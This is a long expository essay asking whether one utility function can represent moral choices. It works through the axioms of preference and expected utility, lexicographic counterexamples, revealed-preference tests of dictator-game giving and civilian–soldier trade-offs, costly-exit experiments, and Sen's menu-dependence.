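# Whether one utility function can represent human choices that involve pride, shame and sacred values

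## What a utility function is and what choices must be like to have one

A utility function assigns a number to each of a person's options, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. Economists use such functions to describe consumers and voters, and philosophers use them to spell out what makes a set of preferences consistent. Few people object to this when the options are brands of flour. Doubts arise when people care what sort of person a choice makes them, as when they give money away because they would be ashamed to keep it, turn down a bribe that no one would ever discover, or refuse to name a price for something they hold sacred. Whether one utility function can describe these choices too depends first on the conditions that choices must meet for any function to describe them. Finding those conditions is largely a mathematical problem, and economists had solved most of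 it by the mid-1950s.

### Preferences come first, numbers second

In economics, a preference is only a comparison between options. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire. For each pair of options, she says whether she prefers the first, prefers the second, or finds them equally desirable. She doesn't say how strong her preference is, so someone who loves A and hates B gives the same answer as someone who finds A slightly nicer.

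A function u represents these preferences if, for any two options A and B, u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the person likes A at least as much as B. Only the order of the numbers matters. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 900, 2 and −17. The gap between 900 and 2 does not measure how much more she likes tea than coffee.

Jeremy Bentham and the economists who followed him thought of utility as pleasure, and explained choices by the amount of pleasure people expected from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. Economists gradually came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a number derived from it. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*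 gives the example of a shopper who takes a banana over an apple. The banana's higher utility records that she prefers it, for whatever reason, and is not itself her reason for taking it.

A utility function is an assignment of numbers that matches a person's preferences, and it need not exist in the person's head. People can have one even if they do not calculate, or if they act from shame rather than for pleasure. A miser and a saint can each have one. A serious objection has to show that no assignment of numbers could match someone's preferences.

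### Completeness and transitivity

Preferences must meet two conditions before a utility function can represent them. One is completeness, which means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. This condition is easy to meet when the options are two investment portfolios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder example: two more people in the world learn to read, or two more people live to sixty. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must rank these or consider them exactly equal. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences adds the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda, and the death of two acquaintances against the death of a friend. Some of these gaps in a person's preferences close once she learns more or thinks harder. Others may never close, because she cannot measure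 the losses on a common scale.

How damaging incomplete preferences are depends on what one takes a preference to be. In what economists call revealed preference theory, a preference is a disposition to choose, so completeness is almost guaranteed, because anyone who faces two options ends up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, which means a person can choose between two options without having ranked them. For example, a rescuer who can reach only one of two swimmers will reach one, but she may not have judged that life the better one to save. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could fill the gaps in her ranking without contradicting herself. Since she could often fill them in several ways, some theorists describe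 her by a set of utility functions instead of one.

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they weakly prefer A to B and B to C, they also weakly prefer A to C ("weakly" allows for indifference). A utility function can represent only transitive preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, their utility function u would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

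The best-known argument that people's preferences *should* be transitive is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument depends on her paying for each swap regardless of the earlier ones, and a collector who foresaw the whole sequence might stop trading.

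A utility function requires transitive preferences, but some examples seem to violate this requirement. Suppose each of a thousand cups of coffee contains one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. This failure seems to reflect the limits of her sense of taste. A more interesting failure occurs when different comparisons draw attention to different features. For example, a buyer might notice speed most when she compares cars A and B, safety when she compares B and C, and beauty when she compares A and C. Larry Temkin has argued that her preferences then need not be transitive. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", and that if the comparison changes how she sees a car, the description of the option should include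 that change. Redescribing options in this way can preserve a utility function in many cases, but the drawbacks depend on how freely one does it.

If the number of options is finite, completeness and transitivity are also enough for a utility function to exist. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by constructing one. They assign 1 to the option the person likes least, or to several if they tie, and set it aside. They then assign 2 to the least liked of those that remain, and continue until none is left.

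### An ordering that no numbers can represent

With infinitely many options, it may be impossible to start the recipe, and completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee a utility function. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticized finance textbooks, including Fama and Miller's, for assuming that these two conditions guarantee one over quantities of goods, which is false even for a single good.

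The standard counterexample uses lexicographic preferences, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. The first good decides, and the second counts only when options tie on the first. A utility function can represent such preferences when there are finitely many options. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema-goer who wants above all to sit far back and who, within a row, wants to sit as far left as possible, near the exit. The cinema has 40 rows of 50 seats. If the seat in row r and column c gets the number 50r − c + 1, the worst seat gets 1, the best gets 2,000, and the rest are numbered in order of preference.

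*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes a car buyer, Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties. We can represent each car as a pair (x, y), where efficiency x and acceleration y each take any value from 0 to 1. Helen's preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them, as the following proof shows.

1. Suppose some function u did. At every level of efficiency x, Helen prefers the quickest car to the slowest, so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). Between those two numbers lies a stretch of the number line that belongs to x.
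2. Take two levels of efficiency, a higher than b. Helen prefers even the slowest car at level a to the quickest at level b, so u(a, 0) is greater than u(b, 1). The stretch for a therefore lies wholly above the stretch for b, and no two stretches overlap.
3. Every stretch, however short, contains a fraction, that is, a ratio of whole numbers. Pick one fraction from each. Since the stretches do not overlap, different levels of efficiency get different fractions.
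4. It is possible to write all the fractions in one endless list. Georg Cantor proved that no such list can hold all the numbers from 0 to 1. So there are not enough fractions to go round, step 3 is impossible, and u does not exist.

The proof rules out every function, including wildly irregular ones, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. It uses only two levels of acceleration, 0 and 1, but it requires the *dominant* good to be infinitely divisible. Suppose instead that the dominant question is whether a person keeps a promise, which is a yes or a no, and that money matters only between options alike in that respect. Then we can assign the number m/(1 + m) to breaking the promise and receiving m dollars, and 1 + m/(1 + m) to keeping it and receiving m dollars. Numbers of the first form are always below 1 and numbers of the second form never are, so no sum of money makes up for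 the broken promise. A person can therefore refuse to sell something at any price and still have a utility function.

Helen's preferences violate continuity. Preferences are continuous if, whenever a person prefers A to B, she also prefers anything close enough to A to anything close enough to B. A small enough change in the options therefore never reverses her preference. Someone who trades a little rice for a little fish normally has continuous preferences. Helen prefers the quicker of two equally efficient cars, but if the quicker car were even slightly less efficient, she would choose the slower one.

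Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that if preferences are continuous as well as complete and transitive, a continuous utility function represents them. In its usual form, his theorem applies to bundles of goods that fill a connected region, meaning one that does not fall into separate pieces.

A defender of utility functions can fairly add that nobody ever faces Helen's problem, because prices come in cents, gauges read to a decimal place or two, and a person meets finitely many options in a lifetime. This seems right as far as the existence of a utility function is concerned. For real choices, then, whether one exists depends mainly on whether the person's preferences are complete and transitive.

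### Choices under risk

So far the numbers only rank the options. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how choices between gambles can also fix the relative distances between the numbers. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can have Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

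The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states when this works. If preferences over gambles meet four conditions, there is a function u on the outcomes such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The conditions are completeness, transitivity and these two:

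- **Continuity.** If a person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p such that a gamble giving A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third prospect C.

Continuity here concerns probabilities, whereas Debreu's condition concerns quantities, and a person may satisfy one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual worry about continuity, which involves death. Let A be ten extra dollars, B the status quo and C losing one's life. Many people say they would keep B rather than accept a gamble between A and C, whatever the odds. But they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, which carries a minute chance of death.

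The promise-keeper above has the same problem if she will not accept even the slightest added risk of breaking her word for any amount of money. She then has an ordinary utility function over sure outcomes but no expected utility function over gambles. The same reply applies to her, since anyone who takes a cheaper, later train to an appointment accepts a small risk of breaking a promise to save money. She might answer that running a risk and selling one's word are different acts, which is plausible but changes the description of the options.

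Many people also violate independence in a problem that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. They choose $2,400 for certain, which is equivalent to a hundred tickets that each pay $2,400, over a lottery with a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If 66 of the $2,400 tickets in each option are changed to pay nothing, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people now choose the larger prize. Independence rules out this switch because both options changed in the same way. One common explanation is that getting nothing feels worse when one could have had $2,400 for sure. If so, a feeling about what one passed up can interfere with representing choices by a utility function, even when the choices involve no moral question.

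### Existence, smoothness and a single good

People who argue about utility functions often confuse claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that some utility function exists. This requires a consistent ordering of the options and, if there are infinitely many options, a mild additional condition.

A utility function need not be continuous or differentiable. Suppose a grower cares only how many full crates of apples she has, so 2.9 crates are worth the same to her as 2. Rounding down to the nearest whole crate gives her a utility function, but it jumps at every whole number, and no continuous function could represent her preferences. Differentiability is a stronger condition than continuity. It rules out corners, so that at every point there is a definite rate at which a bit more of one good makes up for a bit less of another. Someone who values shoes only in pairs has a continuous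 utility function, the smaller of the number of left shoes and the number of right shoes, but it has a corner wherever the two numbers are equal. Economic models usually assume smoothness because it makes calculation easier. A moral example may refute that assumption without showing that no utility function exists.

Another claim is that the function *measures one underlying good*, a view philosophers call value monism. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes it as the idea of a "supervalue", such as Bentham's pleasure, of which all other values are instances or amounts. Chang reports that most philosophers find it implausible. A utility function does not support it. The cinema-goer's formula combines distance from the screen with closeness to the exit, but these are not amounts of a common good. The expected utility scale is closer to a real unit because its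 intervals have meaning, but it places whole outcomes by the gambles a person would accept and does not show how much fairness or pleasure an outcome contains.

### Incommensurable and incomparable

Two goods are incommensurable if they lack a common unit for measuring them. The word goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, even though the diagonal is longer. Chang argues that we may likewise be able to rank fairness and pleasure, as in a list of priorities, even if it makes no sense to call one twenty units more valuable than the other. Incommensurability alone therefore doesn't rule out a utility function, which needs a ranking but no common unit.

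Two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual argument that such options exist relies on small improvements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. The careers don't seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career would then be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong.

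Not everyone accepts the conclusion. One career may in fact be better without our knowing which, or "better" may be a vague word, with borderline cases like "bald". Chang holds that the careers can stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", and so counts them as comparable. A utility function still can't represent parity, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. Usage varies, and Raz and the encyclopedia entry call pairs like the two careers "incommensurable". These arguments are about which option is better, not which one a person prefers. They bear on completeness only if her preferences follow her judgment, so that she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent when she doesn't judge one better or both equally good.

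### Where moral feelings could do damage

Pride and shame are feelings about one's own worth, as judged by oneself or by others. Guilt is about a particular act. A person feels guilty for doing wrong or harming someone and typically wants to confess or make amends, whereas an ashamed person wants to hide. The same act can cause both feelings. A man who has cheated a friend may feel guilty about the friend's loss and ashamed of being a cheat. If the friend tells others, his shame is likely to grow, even though the wrong he did is no greater.

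These definitions do not rule out a utility function. If a woman would rather give ten dollars than feel ashamed of keeping them, giving ranks higher and gets the higher number. Moral feelings prevent a utility function from representing her choices only when they make her preferences violate the conditions it requires.

Sacred values may leave a person with no ranking at all. She may refuse to say which of her two children she loves more, or what payment would make up for the loss of a parent's grave. If she refuses because she has no judgment on the matter, her preferences violate completeness, whatever she does when forced to choose.

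Some values may put a jump in the ranking of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Griffin calls it "trumping" when any amount of one value outranks any amount of another, and "discontinuity" when only a large enough amount of the first value does so. Chang illustrates both with the use of one's limbs and the eating of chocolate. Perhaps no quantity of chocolate makes up for losing even a little finger, which would be trumping, or perhaps a vast quantity would make up for the finger but none for the big toe, which would be discontinuity. Sacred values, which their holders refuse to trade for money, look like this from outside. A utility function may still represent such a ranking, as the promise-keeper's formula shows, but it may not be continuous, and therefore may not be smooth.

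Pride, shame or sacred values may also make a person's ranking of options depend on the menu, that is, on what else the person could have chosen. Suppose a party guest offered small, medium and large slices of cake takes a medium one. Once someone else has taken the large slice, she takes a small one, because she is ashamed to take the biggest slice left. Her ranking of the small and medium slices has reversed, though neither slice has changed. No function that gives each slice one number can fit both choices, unless the description of what she gets includes "being seen to take the biggest".

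## Sharing money with a stranger and weighing lives in war

Economists can't ask a person to rank every pair of options, so they record what she picks from a few overlapping menus and check whether any utility function could have produced all her choices. Such tests provide the strongest evidence that a utility function can fit moral choices. In some, students divide money with strangers, and in another, people judge how many civilians a country should kill to end a war.

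### How two choices can rule out a utility function

Suppose a woman divides money between herself and a stranger, and let (50, 10) mean $50 for her and $10 for him. In the first round, each dollar for the stranger costs her one dollar, and the two amounts can total at most $60. She picks (50, 10). In the second round, each dollar for the stranger costs her three dollars, but she has more to spend, so her amount plus three times his can be at most $110. She picks (20, 30).

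She could have afforded either option in both rounds. In the first, (20, 30) would have used only 50 of her 60, and in the second, (50, 10) would have used only 80 of her 110. No utility function u that increases in both amounts fits what she did:

1. In the first round she could have had (25, 35), which gives both people more than (20, 30). She picked (50, 10) instead, so u(50, 10) ≥ u(25, 35) > u(20, 30).
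2. In the second round she could have had (65, 15), which gives both people more than (50, 10). She picked (20, 30) instead, so u(20, 30) ≥ u(65, 15) > u(50, 10).

Giving more when giving costs more does not by itself rule out a utility function. Someone who always wants equal shares would pick (30, 30) in the first round and (27.5, 27.5) in the second, spending more of her budget on the stranger when the price rises. The function "the smaller of the two amounts" fits both choices. The proof needs the assumption that u is increasing. Without it, a function that gives every option the same number would fit any choices, since it describes a person who is indifferent to everything.

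The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to longer chains of choices. If a person picks A when she could have afforded B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If she also picks B when she could have afforded C, she reveals indirectly that she likes A at least as much as C. GARP requires that she never pick B or C when A would have cost less than she had to spend, and the same rule applies to chains of any length.

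If a finite set of choices from ordinary budgets obeys GARP, then a continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits them. This is the modern form of a theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, as given in *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005). Concave means, roughly, that further amounts of a good never add more utility than earlier ones did. If the choices violate GARP, no utility function in which more is always better fits them. A finite list of budget choices can therefore never show that someone's preferences are discontinuous, because if any such function fits, a continuous one does too.

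People make mistakes, so economists also measure how severe a violation is. Afriat's efficiency index is the fraction to which the budgets must be shrunk to remove the contradiction. In the example, cutting the first budget from 60 to just under 50 makes (20, 30) unaffordable, so the woman's index is 50/60, or about 0.83. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. Many researchers accept a score of 0.95 or higher as consistent enough, following a suggestion by the economist Hal Varian, but that threshold has no deeper justification.

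A person's choices can contradict each other only if the budgets cross. If every option on the first budget line had been cheaper than those on the second, any pair of choices would have passed. Passing is therefore more impressive when a person faced many budgets that crossed often.

### Students who give money away

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran this test on 176 economics students using a version of the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with another who has no say. Giving a dollar usually costs a dollar in this game, but Andreoni and Miller varied the price. One question, for example, asked students to divide 60 tokens worth one point each if kept and two points each if given away, so giving the stranger a point cost half a point. The price ranged from a quarter of a point to four points. Most students answered eight such questions, and the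 last group answered eleven. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters picked one of each student's answers at random and carried it out with an anonymous recipient.

The students gave away 23 percent of the money when a point for the stranger cost them one point, about as much as in earlier dictator games. They gave less when giving cost more, passing on an average of 12.8 out of 40 tokens when a point for the stranger cost a third of a point and 8.0 when it cost three points.

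Of the 176 students, 158 satisfied every version of the axiom that Andreoni and Miller checked. Another 14 had violations that would disappear with an arbitrarily small change in their choices, and only three scored below 0.95. The abstract bases its statement that over 98 percent made choices consistent with maximizing a utility function on these results. The least consistent student scored 0.83, the same score as the woman in the example.

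The students had different ideas of fairness. Forty kept everything every time, so their utility was their own payoff. Twenty-five always equalized the two payoffs, which fits a utility function equal to the smaller payoff. Eleven gave the tokens to whichever person would get more points for them, which fits a utility function equal to the sum of the payoffs. The remaining students fell between these types, and Andreoni and Miller sorted them by which of the three functions came closest. In all, 47 percent of the students were more or less selfish, 30 percent leaned towards equality and 22 percent towards the largest total. The experiment therefore supports a separate utility function for each person rather than a single one for everybody.

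The 98 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because eight questions make a fairly easy test. When Andreoni and Miller simulated students who chose at random, 78 percent violated the axioms on eight budgets and 95 percent on eleven. About a fifth of the simulated students therefore passed the shorter test, though the real students did far better.

Fisman and colleagues ran a much harder test. They showed 76 Berkeley undergraduates 50 budget lines each, with slopes and sizes drawn at random so that the lines crossed often, and asked them to choose a division on each. Only eight students never violated GARP, and all eight kept everything for themselves every time, so nobody who gave money away was perfectly consistent. But 54 of the 76 scored above 0.90 for consistency, and 41 scored above 0.95. By comparison, all 25,000 simulated students who chose at random violated GARP, with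 an average score of 0.60, and only 12 scored above 0.90. With only eight budgets, random choosers averaged 0.91, so a high score on a short test is weak evidence of consistency.

How much these small violations matter depends on the claim. Taken strictly, no increasing utility function represents the choices of the students who gave. Fisman and colleagues think most of the violations are small enough to ignore, which seems reasonable for people moving a mouse pointer 50 times in a row. They went on to fit a formula to each of 45 students who were neither purely selfish nor very inconsistent:

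u = [a × self^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight a student puts on her own payoff, and ρ describes how willing she is to let one payoff fall so that the other can rise. She cares only about the total when ρ is 1 and the weights are equal, and only about the smaller payoff when ρ is hugely negative. For 22 of the 45 students, ρ lay between 0.1 and 0.9, so they spent less on the stranger when giving got more expensive. Another 14 had clearly negative values and spent more on the stranger when giving got more expensive, to limit the gap between the two payoffs.

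Some feelings break the assumption that more is better. Andreoni and Miller asked 34 of their students more questions, in which the division of tokens was fixed and the student chose what a token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. In one, the student held 10 tokens and the stranger held 130. At ten cents a token, the student would get $1 and the stranger $13, and any lower value would leave both with less. Eight students lowered the value at least once, mostly when they were behind. Andreoni and Miller call this jealousy. A utility function can represent it by falling when the stranger gets too far ahead, but only four of the eight students made choices that fit such a function with the usual convex shape.

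### When the stranger already has money

If people care only about the two final payoffs, it should not matter who held the money first. Someone with $10 who likes an even split best would give $5 to a stranger with nothing. If the experimenter first moved $1 of hers to the stranger, she could reach the same split by giving $4. People usually give more than that. In a 1998 experiment by Bolton and Katok, moving $3 to the recipient beforehand reduced the average gift by only 86 cents.

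Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011), in *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving*, therefore repeated the test, but in 12 of the 18 questions the recipient already had money. Only 40 percent of their 119 dictators made choices that exactly fit a utility function of the two payoffs, compared with 90 percent of Andreoni and Miller's students. About 60 and 98 percent, respectively, scored at least 0.95. When Korenok and colleagues added the size of the gift to the utility function as a third good, 66 percent fitted exactly and 87 percent scored at least 0.95.

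Their explanation is that people enjoy giving and also care about the result, which economists call impure altruism. Pride in a large gift, or shame at a small one, would show up in the same way. Adding the gift to the description of the outcome is a modest redescription, because the experimenter can observe how much a person gave without guessing at her feelings. The test also remained meaningful, since 95 percent of the simulated dictators who chose at random still failed it.

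A third of the real ones failed too. Korenok and colleagues show how someone can contradict herself even if she enjoys giving. Suppose she has 40 tokens, worth one point each to her and three each to a stranger who has nothing, and she passes on 3. She gets 37 points and the stranger gets 9. In another question she has 17 tokens, worth three points each to her and one each to a stranger who already has 11 points, and she passes on 8. She gets 27 points and the stranger ends up with 19. If she had passed on 9 tokens in the first question, she would have given more tokens, kept more points and left the stranger with more points than in her second answer. Passing on 4 in the second question would have improved on her first answer in the same three ways, so no utility function that increases in all three can fit both answers.

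In all these experiments, a student chose how much of a sum to give, could vary the amount in small steps, and could not avoid being asked. A function that fits choices in this format may not fit choices outside it. Andreoni and Miller point to two "double-blind" dictator experiments, in which even the experimenters could not tell who had given what. Average giving was 9 percent in one and 15 percent in the other, compared with about 23 percent in ordinary dictator experiments. The payoffs were of the same kind, so a function of payoffs alone would have to change depending on who could see the choice.

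### Civilians and soldiers

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) applied the same test to lives in a war. Country A is certain to defeat country B, whose rulers started the war against the will of its people. If A fights on with conventional weapons, 6 million conscripted soldiers will die, about half from each side, and almost no civilians. If A bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also combine the two. Subjects picked the combination that *felt* morally right from a list that ran from 6 million dead soldiers and no dead civilians to 4 million dead civilians and no dead soldiers.

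The 1,745 American adults in the study answered 21 versions of this question, in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. They then answered all 21 again with one fact about the war changed. Fifteen of the 21 versions offered compromises, and 71 percent of subjects chose a compromise at least once. Most of those who compromised did so repeatedly, so accidental choices can't explain this result.

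To apply GARP, Guzmán and colleagues treated civilians spared and soldiers saved as two goods, with the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed setting the price. Three answers are enough to go round in a circle. Write (2, 2) for 2 million civilians spared and 2 million soldiers saved, and suppose a subject picks:

- (2, 2) when she could have had (1, 4);
- (1, 3) when she could have had (0, 7);
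- (0, 7) when she could have had (2, 3).

Since (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), and (2, 3) is better than (2, 2), her answers imply u(2, 2) ≥ u(1, 4) > u(1, 3) ≥ u(0, 7) ≥ u(2, 3) > u(2, 2). Guzmán and colleagues count each contradictory pair on such a circle, including each option paired with itself, so this one has 15 violations. The most violations possible over the 21 questions is 152. The results below are for the version in which neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war.

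| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Subjects who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer drawn from those real subjects gave to that question | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: a consistent subject who slips once | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The second row is more telling than the first, because anyone who always gives the same extreme answer passes automatically. People who compromised could easily have failed, but most never did. A subject who never bombs a city, for example, passes because her choices fit the function "number of civilians spared". They also fit the rule "spare as many civilians as possible, and only then save soldiers", a lexicographic preference that Guzmán and colleagues say no continuous utility function can represent. The 21 questions cannot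 separate the two, or show whether she would give way at a hundred soldiers per civilian, since the offers stopped at seven. A refusal to trade at any ratio would therefore count as a success for the utility function.

Guzmán and colleagues infer that people rank the outcomes by a "rightness function", a utility function that measures how right each outcome feels. They fitted such a function to the average answers, using a formula much like the one for giving, with a weight between 0 and 1 on civilian lives. The weight was 0.61 when nobody had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and the soldiers were conscripts.

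Because of these shifts, no single function of lives saved fits all of a typical subject's answers. Between the two versions of the war, 78 percent of subjects changed at least some judgments. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a new rightness function for each situation and then discards it. A defender of a single function can make it depend on whether the soldiers volunteered as well as on who survives. That seems fair, because the question includes whether they volunteered, so nobody has to infer it from the answers.

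### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as a refutation of the psychologist Joshua Greene. In Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm, while people use slower reasoning to add up the lives saved. Cushman and Greene had suggested that the alarm acts as an absolute demand, which people cannot weigh against anything else, and had called for experiments to test this. If they were right, people should have compromised only rarely and by mistake.

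Greene (2023) objected, in the title of a letter to the journal that had published the study, that the dual-process theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". He argued that the theory allows people to respond to the number of lives at stake, and cited earlier work with Amitai Shenhav in which emotional aversion and the adding-up of lives combine in one overall judgment. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, responded that this missed their main point. They said that compromises alone did not refute the theory, but that it could not explain compromises that obeyed GARP, since simulated subjects who merely responded to the numbers made dozens of violations. They added that the work with Shenhav concerned how acceptable people find extreme options, and gave no way to predict how many civilians someone would think it right to kill.

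The reply succeeds against the idea of an absolute demand, at least for the large majority who compromised. It is less convincing as proof that people have a rightness function in their heads. A very simple rule can produce the same pattern, although Guzmán and colleagues write that "no inflexible rule can produce GARP-respecting compromises". A subject could always tick the middle option on the list and, where two are in the middle, the one that saves more soldiers. On all 21 lists, her choice would have the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, with ties broken in favor of saving more soldiers, so she would never violate GARP and would compromise all 15 times she can.

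Almost no one can have followed that exact rule throughout, since most subjects changed their answers between versions and nearly all the others stuck to one extreme. On average, subjects also saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But some may have used a looser rule, such as choosing the middle in one version and moving towards one end when the soldiers had volunteered. A utility function would still represent such a subject's answers within each version, even if she had never compared the value of a civilian's life with a soldier's.

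## Paying to avoid being asked to share

The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment could give a stranger as little as they liked, but they had to choose an amount. Outside a laboratory, people can often avoid being asked, by crossing the street before they reach a beggar or by not opening the door to a charity collector. If someone gives when asked but would have paid not to be asked, a utility function based only on the two final payoffs may fit their gifts perfectly and still misrepresent their preferences.

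### The $9 exit

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested whether people would pay to avoid sharing. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University each decided how to split $10, in whole dollars, with an anonymous student in the same room. The recipients had come for an unrelated task and did not know that anyone had money to divide. They would find out afterwards, even if they got nothing, because the experimenter would hand them the instructions. After choosing a split, but before the recipient heard anything, each student received a written offer of $9 instead. If she accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn of the game, and she would not get to leave any sooner.

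Eleven of the 40 students took the $9. When Dana and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 other students, nine did. Across both studies, 17 of the 43 students who had planned to give something took the $9 instead.

Students who took the $9 might have done so for reasons unrelated to the recipient's opinion. Dana and colleagues list three: leaving may feel like getting rid of responsibility, some people may like having no choice left to make, and some may assume that an experimenter who offers an option wants them to use it. The second study therefore randomly assigned 24 students to a private version. The recipient never learned of the game, whether or not the student left, and any gift came with a note calling it an additional payment. All three explanations apply equally to the private version, but only one of the 24 students took the $9.

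| | Recipient would learn of the game (both studies) | Recipient would never learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Students dividing $10 | 61 | 24 |
| Average planned gift | $2.49 | $1.79 |
| Planned to give something | 43 | 13 |
| Of these, took the $9 | 17 | 0 |
| Planned to keep all $10 | 18 | 11 |
| Of these, took the $9 | 3 | 1 |

The exit leaves final amounts of (9, 0). Suppose a student planned an even split and then took the exit. If she cares only about the two final amounts, her choices imply:

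u(9, 0) ≥ u(5, 5) ≥ u(10, 0)

The last step holds because she could have kept the whole $10 when she chose the even split. So she ranks $9 for herself and nothing for the other person, or (9, 0), at least as high as (10, 0). A taste for fairness doesn't help to explain this, because she could also have chosen (9, 1), which is fairer than (9, 0) and still gives her $9. The three students who had planned to keep everything are an even clearer case, since they swapped $10 for $9.

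In the second study, 43 percent of students left when the recipient would otherwise have learned of the game, and 4 percent left in the private version, where the recipient never would. Both versions offered exactly the same amounts, so this difference is very hard to reconcile with a utility function that depends only on the two amounts. Such a function could give (9, 0) the highest number, because nothing in the definition of a utility function requires more money to be better, but then about as many students should have left in the private version.

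People can care about the opinion of a stranger who will never know who they are. Dana and colleagues cite the philosopher Jon Elster's example that most people would not pick their noses in view of a passing train, although they will never see the passengers again. A student may dread looking selfish, which is shame, or letting someone down, which is closer to guilt. Leaving quietly avoids both, so the choice to exit does not show which feeling motivated it.

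### How common reluctant giving is

Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007), in *Is generosity involuntary?*, estimated each subject's exit price, the smallest payment they would accept to leave the game. Someone who wants only money should ask for the whole sum, because she can keep it all by staying. Someone who also likes the recipient to have money should ask for at least that much. The average exit price was 82 percent of the sum, and only 36 percent of subjects had exit prices consistent with selfish or social preferences. On this measure, most people would give up some money to leave.

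The economists Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber let people choose whether to enter a situation where they could share. People shared significantly less when they could stay out, so some of those who share do so reluctantly. When the economists subsidized entry, the total amount shared went up, but entrants shared less on average because the subsidy attracted those who share the least. A researcher who fits a utility function to gifts will therefore estimate people's generosity differently depending on whether they could stay out.

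An older field experiment found the same pattern without any money to divide. Dana and colleagues recount that in 1973 Samuel Gaertner had a Black caller phone white liberals and conservatives in the United States, pretend to have dialled a wrong number with his last dime, and ask them to call a tow truck for him. The liberals were more likely than the conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could. If they had cared mainly about whether he got his tow truck, they would have wanted to hear what he needed.

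### When the ranking depends on the menu

The quiet exit is a case of menu-dependence, because keeping $10 is less attractive when a person could have shared it in front of someone than when sharing was impossible. The best-known examples of menu-dependence come from the economist Amartya Sen and involve table manners. A woman at dinner is offered a fruit basket with one apple left and politely takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. No function that gives each option one number can fit both choices, as with the party guest and her slices of cake, an example adapted from Sen.

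Both women violate a condition that every utility function imposes, which is that the best option on a long menu must also be the best on any shorter menu that still includes it. Similarly, the tallest person in a room remains the tallest when others leave. An apple was the best option when the menu was "nothing, this apple, that apple", but it stopped being the best when the other apple was removed.

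These people don't seem confused. Each follows a simple rule, and anyone who knows the rule can predict what they will do. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we cannot tell whether any set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. If Sen is right, a test like GARP can show that choices fit a certain kind of function, but failing it does not show that the person has contradicted herself.

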